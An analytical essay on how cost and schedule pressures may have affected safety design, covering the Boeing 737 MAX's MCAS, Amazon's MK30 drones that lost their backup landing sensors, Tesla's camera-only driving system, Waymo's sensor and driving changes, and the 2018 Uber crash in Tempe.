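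Boeing's description of MCAS still seems to have affected the FAA's work. According to the Department of Transportation's inspector general, Boeing presented MCAS as a modification of speed trim that would act only in limited conditions, so the FAA's engineers did not examine it closely. An international panel of aviation authorities thought that if FAA specialists had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded an issue paper, a formal document on a certification question. The panel believed that writing one would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the tail surface that pilots move with the control column. None of the 88 issue papers from the MAX's certification was specifically about MCAS. The panel also found that disconnected groups had received information about MCAS in fragments during certification, so Boeing's choice of words was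 probably only part of the problem.

On 30 March 2016, about three hours after the meeting on the MCAS redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual. Boeing told the agency that MCAS operated only far outside normal flight, which described the original design better than the new one. The FAA official who approved the request did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about it either, or whether anyone had coordinated the request with the redesign, though the timing looks suspicious.

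Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, testified that the company wanted to give pilots only the information they would find useful. Overloaded manuals are a problem, but the employees who met in 2013 had talked about cost, certification and training. The committee's staff wrote that it was hard to know whether Boeing had meant to deceive pilots or had shown poor judgement.

### Four seconds or ten

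In its hazard assessment, Boeing did not rate an unwanted MCAS activation as dangerous enough to require a second sensor. The company relied on the pilots as the backup, expecting them to notice the stabilizer moving and follow a known procedure to stop it. Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond to such a condition within four seconds.

In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing's engineers recorded this in at least six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018. They wrote that pilots typically responded in about four seconds, and that the slow response had left this pilot unable to stop the aircraft from flying too fast. At least four Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew of the result. Boeing found no record of sending the document to the FAA and said the rules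 did not require it to.

An aircraft has to be safe with slow pilots as well as typical ones. One slow response does not show that airline pilots usually need ten seconds, and Boeing's figure for a typical response matches the guidance, but a test pilot in a simulator is likely to be more alert to trouble than an airline crew who have never heard of MCAS. The result came more than three years before Boeing made MCAS stronger.

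Boeing also did not test pilots' responses under realistic conditions. It told the FAA in December 2018 that, before certification, it had not used simulator tests to evaluate the combination of failures that could trigger MCAS by mistake, or the combined effects on the flight deck. On the Lion Air flight, the faulty sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and it caused false speed and altitude readings. The US National Transportation Safety Board later noted that multiple simultaneous alerts make it harder for pilots to identify the right procedure.

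Some Boeing engineers had seen the danger. In December 2015, one asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". In June 2016, after MCAS had worked against a test pilot's attempts to trim the aircraft, another asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, unless a pilot fought MCAS and ended up with the aircraft badly out of trim. (CBS News places the test in a simulator, while the committee's records describe a test flight.) That same month, an engineer who asked about faulty sensor data was told that MCAS would shut down immediately, which it did not do in either crash.

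Boeing told the committee that its experts and pilots had considered a faulty sensor and repeated MCAS activation, and had concluded that crews could cope using well-understood techniques. The committee's account of the single-sensor design includes no document that gives cost or training as the reason for it. Both sensors were already on the aircraft, so Boeing would not have had to buy more to use the second. Using both might have required a new alert for when they disagreed, and more training, but the idea that Boeing chose one sensor to avoid this is an inference.

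The MAX was supposed to have an alert that came on when the sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display, so it was inoperative on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing blamed its supplier, although Boeing's own tests in 2015 had missed the fault. The company discovered the problem in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020 when it introduced a larger model, and did not tell airlines or the FAA until after the Lion Air crash. A working alert would have warned the crew that a sensor was wrong, but it would not have stopped MCAS.

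### Cost and schedule

In 2012, Boeing cut 2,000 hours from avionics regression testing, which checks that changes to the electronics have not broken something that used to work, to lower the programme's costs. It also considered cutting 3,000 hours of flight test support and 8,000 hours of work on its engineering simulator, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure does not say that it did so. Without the original totals, these figures do not show how severe the reductions were. Nothing connects the lost testing hours to MCAS, which Boeing expanded four years later.

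Senior managers kept a clock in their conference room that counted down to the aircraft's first power-up and first flight. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the programme, called it an "excitement generator" and acknowledged that it also reminded staff of the schedule. After the first flight, Boeing gave Teal restricted stock options in thanks for keeping to the schedule. This kind of reward is risky under Holmström and Milgrom's theory, because anyone can see whether an aircraft flew on time but few can judge how thoroughly engineers analysed the ways it could fail. The clock and the options show that the schedule mattered to the programme's leaders, but not that it changed a decision about MCAS.

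In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the plant that built the MAX, warned its general manager that schedule pressure was harming quality and safety. Pierson later testified that he told the manager the military would halt production over such problems, and that the manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Boeing kept increasing production. But poor factory work cannot explain the sensor failure on the Lion Air flight, because the sensor was a refurbished replacement that a mechanic had fitted the day before.

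Two decisions about equipment have a clearer link to money. In 2013 an engineer suggested adding synthetic airspeed, a computed estimate that pilots can compare with the measured speed. Boeing had already installed it on the 787, but managers rejected it for the MAX because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training. Synthetic airspeed could have helped the Lion Air crew recognise their false speed readings, but an indicator alone would not have stopped MCAS from moving the stabilizer.

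The other decision was about the flight-deck alerts. Since 1982, new types of airliner have commonly had a crew-alerting system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. The 737's older alerts did not meet the latest rule, but the MAX could qualify for an exception if compliance was impractical, because it was a changed version of an approved aircraft.

In a June 2012 presentation, Boeing staff warned that full compliance would bring "considerable program cost and schedule risk" and would significantly affect pilot training. They planned to argue that the cost was out of proportion to the safety gain, and wanted the finance department to help structure "our cost story". The FAA accepted the argument, and the 737 remained Boeing's only current airliner family without the system.

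The exception was lawful, and the rule allowed Boeing to cite cost as a reason for it. The weakness was that Boeing supplied the cost estimate and stood to gain from a high one. Some experts believe a modern alerting system might have reduced the confusion on both accident flights.

Experts consistently told a special committee set up by the US transportation secretary that certifying the MAX as a new type would not have made it safer. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the aircraft called this conclusion "utterly incorrect", because certification as a new type would have required modern safety features such as better alerts. If the experts were right, Boeing's choice of the cheaper approval route did not itself make the MAX more dangerous.

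### What happened on the two flights

The refurbished sensor gave a false reading on its first flight, the evening before the Lion Air crash. MCAS pushed the nose down and the two pilots struggled against it. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised what was happening and told them to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabilizer. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain recorded several of the warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches, so the next crew did not know what had worked. On their flight MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed 13 minutes after take-off.

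Indonesian investigators also found problems with the maintenance. They rejected the mechanic's photographs of the sensor repair because the photographs showed a different aircraft. The FAA later closed the Florida workshop that had rebuilt the sensor, saying that records were missing and that the workshop had not shown it had adequate equipment and trained staff. The investigators criticised the design as well, finding that relying on one sensor had left the flight controls vulnerable to a single failure and that a crew who did not know about MCAS might mistake it for speed trim.

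The Ethiopian aircraft had no known technical problems before its left sensor began giving false readings soon after take-off. MCAS activated four times in about six minutes. A whistleblower alleged that the airline's staff had opened the aircraft's maintenance records the day after the crash, contrary to normal practice, but nobody has established whether they changed them.

Three of the four pilots whom critics blamed had long experience. The Lion Air captain had flown 737s for more than 5,100 hours and his first officer for more than 4,200. The Ethiopian captain had more than 5,500 hours but had reportedly not trained on the airline's MAX simulator, and his first officer had only 207 hours on the 737.

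Neither poor maintenance nor an incomplete log explains why one false reading could move the tail repeatedly. Poor maintenance can explain the false reading itself, and the incomplete log can explain why the second Lion Air crew was unprepared. The flight to Jakarta partly supports Boeing's belief that pilots could cope, but the crew needed a third pilot to identify the problem.

Boeing was slow to give up the training goal. In January 2019 it argued that pilots needed only Level A training on MCAS, which meant reading about the system. A month earlier, FAA analysts had estimated that without a fix the MAX could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, yet the agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Boeing did not recommend simulator training until January 2020, ten months after the second crash.

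### Testing each link

For some of Boeing's main decisions, the evidence is much stronger than for others that Boeing had a financial incentive, that the incentive affected the decision, and that the decision contributed to the harm.

| Decision | Financial incentive | Effect on the decision | Contribution to the crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft | Clear | Strong evidence from the sequence of events | Indirect, through the larger engines |
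| Describe MCAS as part of speed trim | Clear | Written in the 2013 minutes | Probable, through weaker FAA scrutiny |
| Leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual | Clear | Likely, though Boeing gives another reason | Probable for Lion Air; less clear for Ethiopian, because Boeing had by then told airlines about MCAS |
| Let MCAS rely on one sensor | Possible | Not shown | Clear |
| Expand MCAS without a new failure analysis | Possible | Not shown | Probable |
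| Reject synthetic airspeed | Clear | Strong evidence | Uncertain |
| Keep the older crew alerts | Clear | Written in the 2012 presentation | Possible |
| Cut regression testing | Clear | Clear | Not shown |

The evidence of a commercial motive is strongest for what Boeing told others about MCAS, and among the weakest for the use of a single sensor, the decision that contributed most directly to the crashes. The goal of avoiding simulator training plausibly did its damage mainly by discouraging staff from drawing attention to MCAS. Closer attention from the FAA, airlines or pilots might have exposed the reliance on one sensor in time. The Southwest discount gave Boeing more reason to avoid simulator training, but the 2013 discussions were about costs to Boeing and airlines in general, and Boeing would have wanted to avoid the training even without the discount.

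Boeing's defence that it followed the rules has some support, but it is a weak answer to the charge of commercial influence because the rules let Boeing keep the ten-second test result to itself. In a draft review after the Lion Air crash, FAA staff found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency about MCAS but no breach of the regulations. The committee concluded that the rules were at fault. Good Morning America reported that Stephen Dickson, then head of the FAA, denied that the certification system was broken but conceded that it could improve. Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) reported that Boeing said it had learned "many hard lessons" from the accidents and from its own mistakes.

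## Removing sensors and backups to save cost

Boeing fitted a second angle-of-attack sensor to the 737 MAX, but other manufacturers leave out backup devices altogether. Backups are an early target for savings because they add a known amount to the cost of every unit built but help only in the rare event that the main device fails.

Suppose a $200 backup sensor would prevent one serious crash for every 10,000 cars over their working lives, and each crash would do $5 million of harm. Fitting it to 100,000 cars costs $20 million and prevents ten crashes, or $50 million of harm. A company that bears 30% of the harm saves only $15 million, so it leaves the sensor out. A trial fleet of 1,000 cars without the sensor has about a 90% chance of never having a crash that the sensor would have prevented, so engineers who wanted the sensor will probably have no accident to cite as evidence.

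### What voting adds, and what rain takes away

A delivery drone has to detect when it has landed so that it can stop its motors. Suppose a sensor wrongly indicates a landing on 1 flight in 1,000. With one sensor, the drone shuts down in the air on 1 flight in 1,000. With three sensors and a majority vote, it shuts down only if at least two of them are wrong at once. If their errors are independent, the probability is

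3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

The first term covers the three ways exactly two sensors can err, and the second covers all three erring. Two extra sensors cut the risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 3 in a million.

Engineers could instead require all three sensors to agree, which would lower the risk of a false shutdown to 1 in a billion. But then if any one sensor failed to register a real landing, the propellers would keep spinning on the ground. If each sensor misses 1 landing in 1,000, this would happen in about 3 landings in 1,000. A two-out-of-three vote keeps both kinds of error at about 3 in a million.

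These figures assume that the sensors err independently. Suppose it rains on 1% of flights, and each sensor has a 10% chance of a false reading in the rain and none in dry weather. Each sensor still errs on 1 flight in 1,000 overall. But two or more sensors err together on 2.8% of rainy flights, so the vote fails on 280 flights in a million, over 90 times as often as with independent errors. If rain causes all three sensors to err whenever it causes one to err, the vote is no better than a single sensor.

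The scale of the business determines how much this matters. Amazon aims to make 500 million drone deliveries a year by 2030, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. With one landing per delivery, the invented error rates above would have these results:

| Arrangement | False shutdowns per million flights | False shutdowns a year at 500 million flights |
|---|---|---|
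| One sensor | 1,000 | 500,000 |
| Two-out-of-three vote, independent errors | 3 | 1,500 |
| Two-out-of-three vote, each sensor has a 10% chance of error in rain | 280 | 140,000 |
| Two-out-of-three vote, rain misleads all three together | 1,000 | 500,000 |

A company can avoid most of the damage from a single cause that makes several sensors fail together by mixing different kinds of sensor. Rain can confuse a laser but is unlikely to press a mechanical switch. Three identical lasers are therefore worth much less than one laser and two switches, even if they cost the same. Mud or ice might still jam both switches at once.

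### Two Amazon drones that stopped their motors in the air

*Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg investigation carried in Claims Journal, gives the fullest public account of two crashes on 16 December 2024. That morning, Amazon was testing new software on its MK30 delivery drone at a range in Pendleton, Oregon. One drone dropped its package at a dummy house and flew back to land on an asphalt pad. At 217 feet, it cut power to all six propellers and fell to the ground. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same from 183 feet. Nobody was hurt.

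The drones estimated their height using lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. According to National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) documents that Bloomberg reviewed, false lidar readings led the software to register a landing and shut off the motors. A software update had made the sensors more prone to false readings in rain. The NTSB's statement of probable cause, as reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, attributes the loss of power to "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update". It doesn't mention rain or a missing backup.

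Bloomberg described light rain, but FLYING reported that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. A light shower could have missed the nearest weather station, or something else could have disturbed the lidar. In either case, the altitude was false and the update played a part.

Amazon's previous drone, the MK27, had a lidar and two squat switches, metal prongs under the body that the ground pushed in on landing. One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that the MK27 confirmed a landing only when two of the three sensors agreed. The MK30 has no squat switches. Under the MK27's rule, two unpressed switches would have overridden a false lidar reading at 217 feet, and the motors would have kept running. Three people familiar with the drone told Bloomberg that this backup might have prevented the crashes.

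Amazon called the reporting misleading. Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented an accident. She also said that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, that the MK30 was safer and more reliable than earlier models, and that regulators had reviewed the design. The objection has some force, since nobody has tested an MK30 with squat switches. The MK30 could also be safer overall and still be worse in one respect. But Kudrna also said that Amazon now uses multiple sensor inputs so that a stray lidar reading cannot cause an accident. The voting rule gave the MK27 that protection, and the two crashes suggest that the MK30 lacked an effective form of it in December.

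The MK30 had other backups. Chain Store Age's *Amazon resumes drone deliveries* describes a separate computer that monitors the main flight controls and can hand over to a backup controller. This protects the drone if a computer fails, but it may not help if both computers receive the same wrong altitude. Amazon's engineers knew that a single problem could disable both a component and its backup. In its account of the drone's testing, Amazon gives the example of both drawing on the same power source, which its team looked for and designed out.

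Nobody has established why Amazon removed the switches. Bloomberg noted that engineers often drop parts they consider redundant to save cost and weight as a product moves into manufacturing, and that technology companies have come to favour software that interprets camera and sensor data. One of its sources suggested that the MK30 has less need to detect the ground because it drops packages from about 13 feet, whereas Amazon designed the MK27 to be able to land in customers' gardens. The MK30 still has to land at its base, however, and both drones were about to do so. Saving money is a possible motive, but no document or named witness supports it. There is fairly good evidence that the switches would have helped.

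Amazon develops, owns and operates its drones, so it paid for these crashes itself. It suspended deliveries in January 2025, though it said the crashes were not the main reason. It had found that dust in Arizona could also distort the altitude readings. The FAA approved changes to the altitude system in March, and deliveries resumed in April. MK30s have since hit a crane and an internet cable, and Daleo (2026) reported in *Amazon Drone Damages Michigan Resident's Garage* that one hit a power line. A landing switch would not have prevented these collisions.

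### Tesla's cameras and Waymo's smaller sensor set

Tesla has gone further than most carmakers in removing sensors. In mid-2021 it began to drop radar, which detects objects with radio waves, and to rely on cameras alone. It removed the short-range ultrasonic sensors in 2022, according to *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), a Chinese article labelled as AI-generated. The article says Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, justified removing sensors by arguing that sensors that contradict each other confuse the system and create more risk than a single kind of sensor does.

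The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, has spent two years examining how the camera-only system copes with poor visibility. The system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), is driver assistance despite its name. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes, including one that was fatal and one that caused an injury. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

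The day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA in June 2024, Tesla began work on an update to the software that detects when the cameras' visibility is poor. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage at which it decides whether to seek a recall. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

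The agency is investigating a failure to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver, which better software might fix. It has not found that removing radar caused these crashes. Radar needs no light, so it could plausibly have detected some of the vehicles the cameras missed, but this has not been shown.

When a car relies on one kind of sensor, the driver becomes the backup, much as Boeing's pilots were for MCAS. This backup costs Tesla nothing, but drivers can help only if the warning comes in time and is hard to miss. In a July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla why a 2024 update had changed the warning of degraded performance from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of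 cameras. Only the document's title is public, and it is poor evidence of what Tesla's engineers concluded.

The evidence about why Tesla removed radar is thin and partly contradictory. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article by the news site Electrek, repeats earlier reports that engineers warned Musk that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras and that he overruled them. It adds that he later conceded in private messages that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no available radar was good enough, which is an argument about quality as well as price. According to 试驾备忘录, Tesla then developed its own high-precision radar, fitted it to some cars and abandoned it because it made the combined signal noisier. Removing a part from every car clearly saves money, but these accounts do not show that this was the deciding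 reason.

Waymo has also cut the number of sensors but kept all three main kinds. Its sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, while the previous system had 29 cameras and five lidars. Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver* reports a 42% reduction in total sensors. Waymo (2026) says that covering the surroundings takes fewer of its new 17-megapixel cameras than 5- or 8-megapixel ones, and that lidar and radar have become much cheaper across the industry. The cameras have built-in cleaning, and lidar and radar take over when the cameras' view is limited. Automotive Dive reports that the vehicle retains backup steering and braking.

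Waymo therefore saved mostly by removing duplicates of the same kind of sensor, whereas Tesla removed sensors that fail for different reasons from those it kept. Glare or fog can defeat duplicates together, so Waymo's cut should reduce safety less per sensor removed. Waymo (2024) promised a "significantly reduced cost, without compromising safety", but the safety claim still needs testing on the new hardware. The nearly 200 million driverless miles that Waymo cited in February 2026 came from its earlier vehicles, as the new system was only starting to drive without anyone behind the wheel.

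Waymo's and Tesla's business models also give them different reasons to pay for sensors. Suppose extra sensors cost $10,000 per car. If a robotaxi covers 300,000 miles in its life, its fares have to cover about 3 cents a mile for the sensors, while the owner of a private car that covers 100,000 miles pays 10 cents a mile. Waymo also has no driver to take over and operates many of its own cars, so it bears more of the cost of a missed hazard. Tesla has to persuade private buyers to pay for sensors whose value they can hardly judge.

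### When fewer sensors can be safer

Musk's argument about conflicting signals is sound in some circumstances. Suppose a company adds two poor sensors, each wrong once in 20 readings, to a good one that is wrong once in 1,000. Even if their errors are independent, a majority vote is now wrong about 2.6 times in 1,000, because the two poor sensors are sometimes both wrong and outvote the good one. The company would have paid for extra hardware and made the machine less safe. If there are instead two equally good sensors and they disagree, the software can tell that one is wrong but not which.

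This is an argument more against bad sensors and crude voting than against using different kinds of sensors. Software can give each sensor more weight in the conditions where it works best, for example by relying on radar in fog and on cameras to read traffic lights. Doing this well takes a lot of engineering and data, so a company that removes a sensor saves on software as well as parts.

Every extra device can also break. If each sensor had a 1% chance of failing in a year, a vehicle with 40 sensors would have a 33% chance of at least one failure, compared with 21% for a vehicle with 23. Most such failures would lead to repairs rather than crashes, but repairs can introduce new faults. On a drone, each part also adds weight, which leaves less capacity for packages or batteries and makes the drone hit harder if it falls.

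Cheaper systems may also reach more people and so prevent more crashes overall. Suppose an expensive safety system prevents half of a car's crashes but only 10% of cars have it, while a cheaper one prevents 30% and 40% of cars have it. If all cars start with the same risk, the expensive system prevents 5% of all crashes and the cheaper one 12%. This argument works only if the cheaper system prevents crashes, and it weakens as sensors get cheaper. 试驾备忘录 reports that lidar in China now costs on the order of 1,000 yuan and appears in cars that sell for around 100,000 yuan.

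Engineers could test much of this without putting anyone at risk. They could record drives in fog, dust and low sun with every sensor running, replay them through versions of the software with and without radar, and count the missed hazards and false alarms. Each version would need its own training, since software designed around radar would do badly if someone switched the radar off. NHTSA has asked Tesla for some of the necessary data, including how far away FSD's sensors can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and any comparisons from before and after the move to cameras.

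Crash rates on real roads would be more convincing but are harder to get. Calculating a rate from the nine crashes requires the number of miles that FSD drove in poor visibility, but NHTSA has requested monthly mileage by driving mode and model, not by weather. Tesla also told the agency that gaps in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, so there may have been more than nine.

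Amazon could directly test what the MK30 lost by not having squat switches. It could fit them to some drones, record their readings without letting them control anything, and fly in rain and dust. Each time the altitude system registered a landing while both switches were still unpressed, Amazon would have found an error that the switches might have caught.

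## Tuning the software between caution and smooth service

Even when all its sensors are working, an autonomous car often cannot identify what is ahead. A shape beside the road might be a child or a plastic bag, and the software has to brake or carry on before it is clear which. The right choice depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed hazard. Companies have commercial reasons to care about both, and they can express those reasons as numbers in the software.

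### The braking threshold

Let q be the probability that the hazard is real, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed hazard. If the car brakes, it makes a mistake only when there is no hazard, so its expected cost is (1 − q) × F. If it carries on, its expected cost is q × M. Braking is cheaper when q × M is greater than (1 − q) × F, which is the same as

q > F / (F + M)

This assumes that braking always prevents the harm and that a correct decision costs nothing.

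Suppose a false alarm costs 1 and a missed hazard costs 10,000. The car should then brake whenever the probability of a hazard exceeds 0.01%. But suppose the company sets the cost of a false alarm at 20, because needless stops drive passengers away, and the cost of a missed hazard at 2,000, because it expects to pay for only a fifth of the harm. The threshold then rises to about 1%, a hundred times higher.

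The difference matters when the software is unsure whether an object is a hazard. Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 such objects, each with a 0.1% chance of being a real hazard, and ten are real. With the first pair of costs, braking for all of them costs 9,990 and braking for none costs 100,000, so the cars brake every time. With the company's costs, braking for all of them costs 199,800 and braking for none costs 20,000, so the cars never brake and hit all ten real hazards.

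Needless braking is more than an annoyance because it can also hurt people. The car behind may not stop in time. Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, reports that sudden braking and unpredictable manoeuvres in Waymo and Zoox robotaxis have injured test drivers, some of whom needed months off work.

However, this argument justifies only a modest rise in the threshold. If one needless stop in 100 led to a rear-end collision costing 100, F would rise from 1 to 2 and the threshold from 0.01% to 0.02%. Safety alone would justify a threshold of 1% only if nearly every needless stop caused such a collision.

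A car can also vary how strongly it responds. Easing off the accelerator does little harm if the shape turns out to be a bag, so the threshold for slowing gently can be much lower than the threshold for braking hard. Most engineers limit how hard the car may brake, or make it check again before reacting, rather than writing F and M directly into the code. These settings still imply a judgment about how F compares with M.

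### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which draws on data from the car.

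| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, assumed to be stationary | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, soon assumed to be travelling along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
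| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle in the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | | Operator starts to steer; the car is doing 39 mph |

Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it stopped using the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It relied instead on assumptions, such as that a vehicle would follow its lane and that an unknown object would stay still. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had reason to expect them, since its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and it trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers.

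When the software finally recognised the emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had designed this "action suppression" for any situation that required braking harder than 0.71 g or a very abrupt increase in braking. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard or find another path, and the operator time to take over. Uber told investigators that it was worried about false alarms causing extreme manoeuvres. During the pause, no evidence of a hazard could trigger hard braking. The car travelled about 60 feet in that second, and the software did not alert the operator that the pause had begun.

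If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after the pause, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the speed of impact. This design treated a crash at 39 mph as no worse than one at 20 mph, though a pedestrian is much more likely to survive the slower one.

Removing the pause alone would not have reduced the impact speed much, because the software also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that immediate braking within that limit would still have led to an impact at 30 to 35 mph. With the quicker build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

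Keeping a record of Herzberg's path would have helped far more. Uber later simulated the crash with new software that kept an object's history when its classification changed and accounted for jaywalking. The new software identified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, started braking more than 4 seconds before it and avoided the collision. Better prediction lets a car brake earlier and more gently, which can reduce missed hazards without adding false alarms. Uber also dropped action suppression and reported no increase in false alarms, though by then it had lowered its top test speed from 45 mph to 25 mph.

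The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber and Volvo said the two systems were incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. The companies had solved both problems by the time testing resumed in December 2018.

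The human safeguard also failed. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent it. The operator was alone because Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one the previous autumn, which let it run more cars.

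### What investigators found and what employees said

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising operators weakly, and failing to guard against the complacency that sets in when people monitor a machine that rarely fails. It attributed these failings to an inadequate safety culture. The self-driving unit had no safety division or dedicated safety manager, and supervisors rarely watched footage from the cameras pointed at operators.

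The claim that there was pressure for a smoother ride comes from the press and appears in none of the agency's findings. Matousek and Bort, in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, draw on employees and internal documents to report that the unit turned off emergency braking partly to impress Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, who was due to take a test ride around April 2018. An earlier article, Matousek's *Uber employees were reportedly panicking*, relays New York Times reporting that the cars had trouble meeting internal goals and that staff were anxious about the ride. A blog post, *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, argues that the project's survival depended on a smoother ride, since a passenger will forgive one stop for a phantom obstacle but not three.

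Such a demonstration raises F in the braking rule. A needless stop on an ordinary test run wastes a few seconds, but if it happens in front of an executive who can close the project, everyone might lose their jobs. This incentive is plausible, and several employees described it, but its effect on the design is less certain. Matousek and Bort do not say whether the features that Uber turned off were Volvo's or its own, and the two companies gave a technical reason for disabling Volvo's.

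Business Insider also reported that engineers had completely disabled the car's ability to brake hard, citing safety reasons. But according to the NTSB, the car could still brake at up to 0.71 g after the one-second pause if that would prevent a collision. Uber's stated worry about false alarms could reflect a wish to avoid rear-end crashes, to please Khosrowshahi, or both. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in which Uber's cars were driving themselves, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of those 25 followed needless braking.

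Days before Herzberg's death, a manager in Uber's self-driving unit emailed executives about safety problems, according to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018). But pressure for a smooth ride cannot easily explain the most damaging technical flaw, which was that the software discarded Herzberg's path. That flaw looks more like a mistake in an unfinished system that Uber was already testing on public roads.

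### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo has been more open about why it changed its cars' behaviour. Its robotaxis used to let other drivers go first at junctions and could sit for minutes behind a double-parked van. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) reported that Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, said the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive", which he called "really necessary for us to actually scale this up in San Francisco". One regular passenger told Bindley that she now takes Waymos downtown, which she used to avoid doing because the cars weren't agile enough.

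The company also gives reasons unrelated to revenue. Ludwick said that cars that are too passive become disruptive. Traffic rules can also conflict. A driver should not cross a double yellow line but should not obstruct traffic either, so Waymo's cars now cross the line to get around a stopped delivery truck, as most people would. Another Waymo manager, David Margines, argued that assertive cars are more predictable to other drivers. SFist (2025) reported the company's claim that the change had made its cars safer, but noted that the publication had not seen the data.

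These arguments are reasonable. Excessive caution causes problems for people outside the car, as when stalled robotaxis got in the way of San Francisco's firefighters. But the change also shortens trips and lets each car earn more fares, so Waymo would have a reason to make it even if the safety benefit were small.

Critics point to several incidents. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, watched a Waymo make an illegal U-turn. That autumn, another Waymo killed a well-known neighbourhood cat. A man on a crosswalk told Bindley that a Waymo started to accelerate as soon as he was past its front, and she describes another changing lanes without signalling. One resident had heard from a friend about a car rolling through a stop, though Waymo says it designs its cars to stop completely.

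The cat's death is weak evidence about tuning, since a cautious driver can hit a cat too. The U-turn is the best-documented violation. When police in San Bruno pulled the car over for it, they could not issue a ticket because California law did not yet let them cite a car without a driver. A human driver would have risked a fine, so the law made assertive driving cheaper for Waymo than for its human competitors.

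Waymo's safety record does not suggest that the change has caused many serious crashes. In late 2025 the company reported that its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers. By September 2026 the figure for serious crashes was 95%, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). The improvement does not prove that assertiveness helped, because Waymo also changed its software in other ways and expanded to new places. A better test would compare near misses, hard braking and traffic violations per mile on the same streets just before and after the change.

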